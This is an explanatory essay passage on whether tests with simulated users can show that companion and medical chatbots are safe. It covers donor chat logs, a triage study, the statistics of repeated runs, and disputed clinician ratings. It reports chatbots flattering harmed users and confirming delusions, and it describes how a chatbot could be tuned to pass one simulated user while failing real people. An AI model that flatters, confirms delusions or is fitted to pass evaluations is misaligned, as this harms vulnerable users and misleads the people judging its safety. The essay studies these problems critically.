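Passing would be weaker evidence, partly because there were only 18 donors. If half of them withdrew after the chatbot contradicted them, the 95% confidence interval for similar users would run from about 27% to 73%. All the donors had reported harm, so researchers can't learn from the logs how to simulate similar people who weren't harmed. The original chatbots also flattered these users much of the time, so there are few examples of how the users responded to honesty. Researchers could at least examine the occasions when a chatbot did push back.

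### Is it enough to find bad behaviour?

Defenders of simulation can reply that a safety test doesn't have to predict what will happen to real users. If a chatbot tells a simulated user that his dead wife is speaking through it, the company should fix that before a real widower sees it, even without knowing how many widowers would believe it.

Simulated users have revealed unsafe behaviour in medical chatbots. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India that advise people on how urgently they need medical care. The researchers based their simulated users on real conversations and had local teams check them. Developers responded to the unsafe behaviour by changing the chatbots' instructions and the software around the model. The researchers believe this process reduces the number of failures that reach real users but does not eliminate them, and they recommend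 monitoring the chatbots after release.

A simulation that finds no bad behaviour is less informative than one that finds some. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each profile three times with each chatbot, and a chatbot that fails half the time would pass all three runs one time in eight. More runs easily solve this, since a chatbot that fails even one time in 20 has less than a 1% chance of passing 100 runs. But all 100 runs would use the same simulated user, and a company could tune its chatbot to handle that user perfectly while still failing people who express themselves differently.

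The defenders' reply is convincing for behaviour that is clearly wrong whatever its effects, such as confirming a delusion, encouraging suicide or giving a false answer about medicines, but much less convincing for warmth and friendship. If a chatbot tells a lonely user, "I'll miss this," a judge model might mark the reply as encouraging dependence, yet the severely lonely students in China who talked to Replika became less lonely. Clinicians don't have a settled answer either. When two of them rated how concerning the same exchanges were in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, their ratings correlated at only 0.41. Whether the reply is bad depends on what it does to lonely people over time, so researchers who penalise it in a scoring rule are assuming an answer they would need a trial to find.
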